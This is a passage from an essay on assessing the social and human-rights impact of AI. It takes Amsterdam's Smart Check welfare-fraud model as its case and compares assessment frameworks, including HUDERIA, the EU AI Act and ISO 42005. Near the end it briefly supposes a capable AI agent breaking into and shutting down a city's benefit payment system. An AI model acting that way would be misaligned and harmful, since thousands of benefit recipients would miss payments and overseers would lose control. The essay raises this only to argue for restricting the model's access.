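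Complaints would not have been enough to detect discrimination. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council written after the pilot, reports 301 complaints in three years about how staff had treated people. The city did not sort these by type, and since 2020 it had registered only four with the word "discrimination" in their description. The letter also announces an experiment that would add random checks to those based on suspicion, to find out whether staff were biased. This is a much better measure than complaints, although it means investigating some people whom nobody suspects.

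### Findings and paperwork

The assessment was useful because it brought up the advance payment and the question of whether to build this kind of model at all, neither of which came out of the city's fairness tests. City council member Elisabeth IJmker similarly wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people personally.

A seven-area assessment might also have led the city to look at parents, since an assessor who asks who might go hungry will soon think of families. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, and the city later said that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. But Lighthouse needed a fairness test to find this disparity, and anyone who remembered Rotterdam could have thought of running one without the seven areas. The seven areas can suggest which groups to test,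 but they could not have shown that the model was biased against migrants in 2022 or that the bias had reversed by 2023.

Filling in the environmental and political rows was a formality. The health row added little to what the city knew, because it had already written in its register that investigations can be annoying and that it wanted to prevent unnecessary ones. The larger danger is that officials would treat the whole table as a formality. Amsterdam had already completed a data protection assessment, an AI assessment and a human rights assessment, and still went ahead despite the committee's objection. Another assessment would not have changed that decision unless somebody had the power to act on it.

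### Who owes what to whom

A human rights assessment starts from duties. If the city searches an applicant's bank records without good reason, it breaches her right to private life, and she can take the city to court. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a single mother, after a neighbour who worked there had secretly recorded visits from a male friend. She sued and won. A seven-area assessment would have listed her lost income but not who had to restore it.

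In 2024 the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that promotes human rights, adopted a voluntary method called HUDERIA. Assessors study the setting in which people will use an AI system, consult those it may affect, and rate the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The ratings depend on how serious a harm is, how many people it reaches, whether it is reversible and how likely it is. The assessors then plan how to reduce the risks. HUDERIA covers most of the UN's steps, so a city that used it properly would gain little from the seven areas except a reminder to ask about things like food.

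Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require public bodies and some companies to assess how high-risk AI systems could affect fundamental rights before they first use them. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what could harm those groups, how staff will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must also send the results to a regulator. Smart Check would almost certainly have needed an assessment, because the Act lists systems that authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for benefits. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the regulation that banned nudification apps postponed it to 2 December 2027. Article 27's main weakness compared with the UN method and HUDERIA is that it doesn't require a city to consult the people affected.

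ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, guides organisations in assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. It covers when to do an assessment, who should approve it, and how to document the system, its data and its foreseeable misuse. It would suit a software supplier that already follows similar standards for quality or security. But it is voluntary, and it leaves the organisation a lot of freedom to decide which effects are serious.

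The most practical approach for a city would be to do the legally required assessment and use the seven areas in the part about harm to each group.

### Can human security weaken human rights?

Some human rights scholars would object even to this. Howard-Hassmann (2012), in *Human Security: Undermining Human Rights?*, argues that the broad version of human security mostly renames problems that human rights law already covers. States that have ratified the treaties must respect people's rights whether or not it suits their policies. Individuals can take violations of these rights to a court or a UN committee, but they have no standing under human security, which lets governments choose what to protect. Howard-Hassmann fears this could help governments deflect attention from their violations. Roznai (2014), in *The Insecurity of Human Security*, also thinks it is more useful to focus on civil,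 political, economic, social and cultural rights than to promote a new concept.

Amsterdam illustrates the danger. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year, which could pay for a great deal of help. An official who added up gains and losses, as some methods of ranking risks do, might have accepted a model that was unfair to migrants because more people would benefit. A right to equal treatment forbids that trade-off, but human security gives the migrants no such protection because it places no new legal obligations on states.

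The best reply is that people also suffer harms against which they have no legal claim. Howard-Hassmann accepts this for the narrower version of human security, citing climate change, and financial crises that hurt people who otherwise enjoy all their rights. She does not extend the point to the everyday worries that make up most of the seven areas, but it applies well to some AI harms. If a graduate gets no job offer because employers use AI for junior work, her rights have probably not been violated, since no particular employer owed her a job.

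The same is true of some welfare applicants. Suppose the city has a fair reason to investigate a woman, finishes within the legal time limit and finds nothing wrong. She may still have missed her rent, even if the city respected all her rights. A rights assessor could ask whether the investigation was proportionate, but if it was, she has little legal recourse. An assessor using the seven areas would still record the loss, and the city can choose to pay her an advance.

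An assessor can guard against the problem Howard-Hassmann fears by adding a column that names the right at stake and who must respect it. The city may not trade a listed right for savings. If the column is empty, elected politicians have to decide whether to help anyway.

### A model with no fixed users

Smart Check had one task and one group of applicants, but a general-purpose chatbot has many uses and many kinds of users. An assessor who asked which of its possible users were already insecure would have to include much of humanity. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that such models cannot practically be assessed without a defined range of operating conditions, because they have too many uses, each with its own risks. She proposes borrowing a practice from self-driving cars, whose engineers specify the conditions in which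 a car should drive safely, such as certain roads and weather. AI developers would do the same, and auditors could then look for harms within those conditions and for ways the system might end up outside them.

Companies sell general-purpose models largely because people can use them for almost anything, so a developer is unlikely to accept a narrow range of uses. A customer can restrict the uses much more easily. If Amsterdam let caseworkers use a chatbot to summarise applications, for example, it could limit the chatbot to summaries, block recommendations to investigate and require caseworkers to read the original applications too. An assessor could then fill in the seven areas much as before.

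The bias test would have to change because Smart Check's developers could leave nationality out of its 15 characteristics, but a chatbot that reads whole applications will also process the names and birthplaces in them. The city could submit 1,000 applications twice, changing only the name, and check whether the summaries cast more suspicion on the applicant.

The developer can't do this for every customer, but it can study uses that are very common or especially dangerous, as OpenAI did when it estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning. The developer should also tell customers where the model is weak, for instance in certain languages, so that each doesn't have to find out separately.

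Both of them would still miss some uses. An applicant might ask a chatbot on her own phone what income she has to declare, and get a wrong answer. Dutch law counts any failure to give the required information as fraud, as the city's letter to the council explains. The city didn't choose that chatbot, and the chatbot's developer may not have thought of Dutch welfare forms. But caseworkers might notice the same mistake in dozens of applications, and the city could then warn applicants and tell the developer.

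The developer should test for catastrophic capabilities before any city signs a contract, and again for each major new version, because a welfare office lacks the expertise to do it. For Smart Check, one line would have been enough, since the model could only produce a score and there was nothing to test.

For a general-purpose model, the city would need to see the developer's results before deciding which systems the model may access. A model that is very good at breaking into networks is a much greater risk as an agent with access to the payment system than as a tool that summarises one document at a time. If it shut down the payment system, up to 35,000 people could miss their benefits in the same week. The city should restrict the model's access and keep a backup way to pay people.
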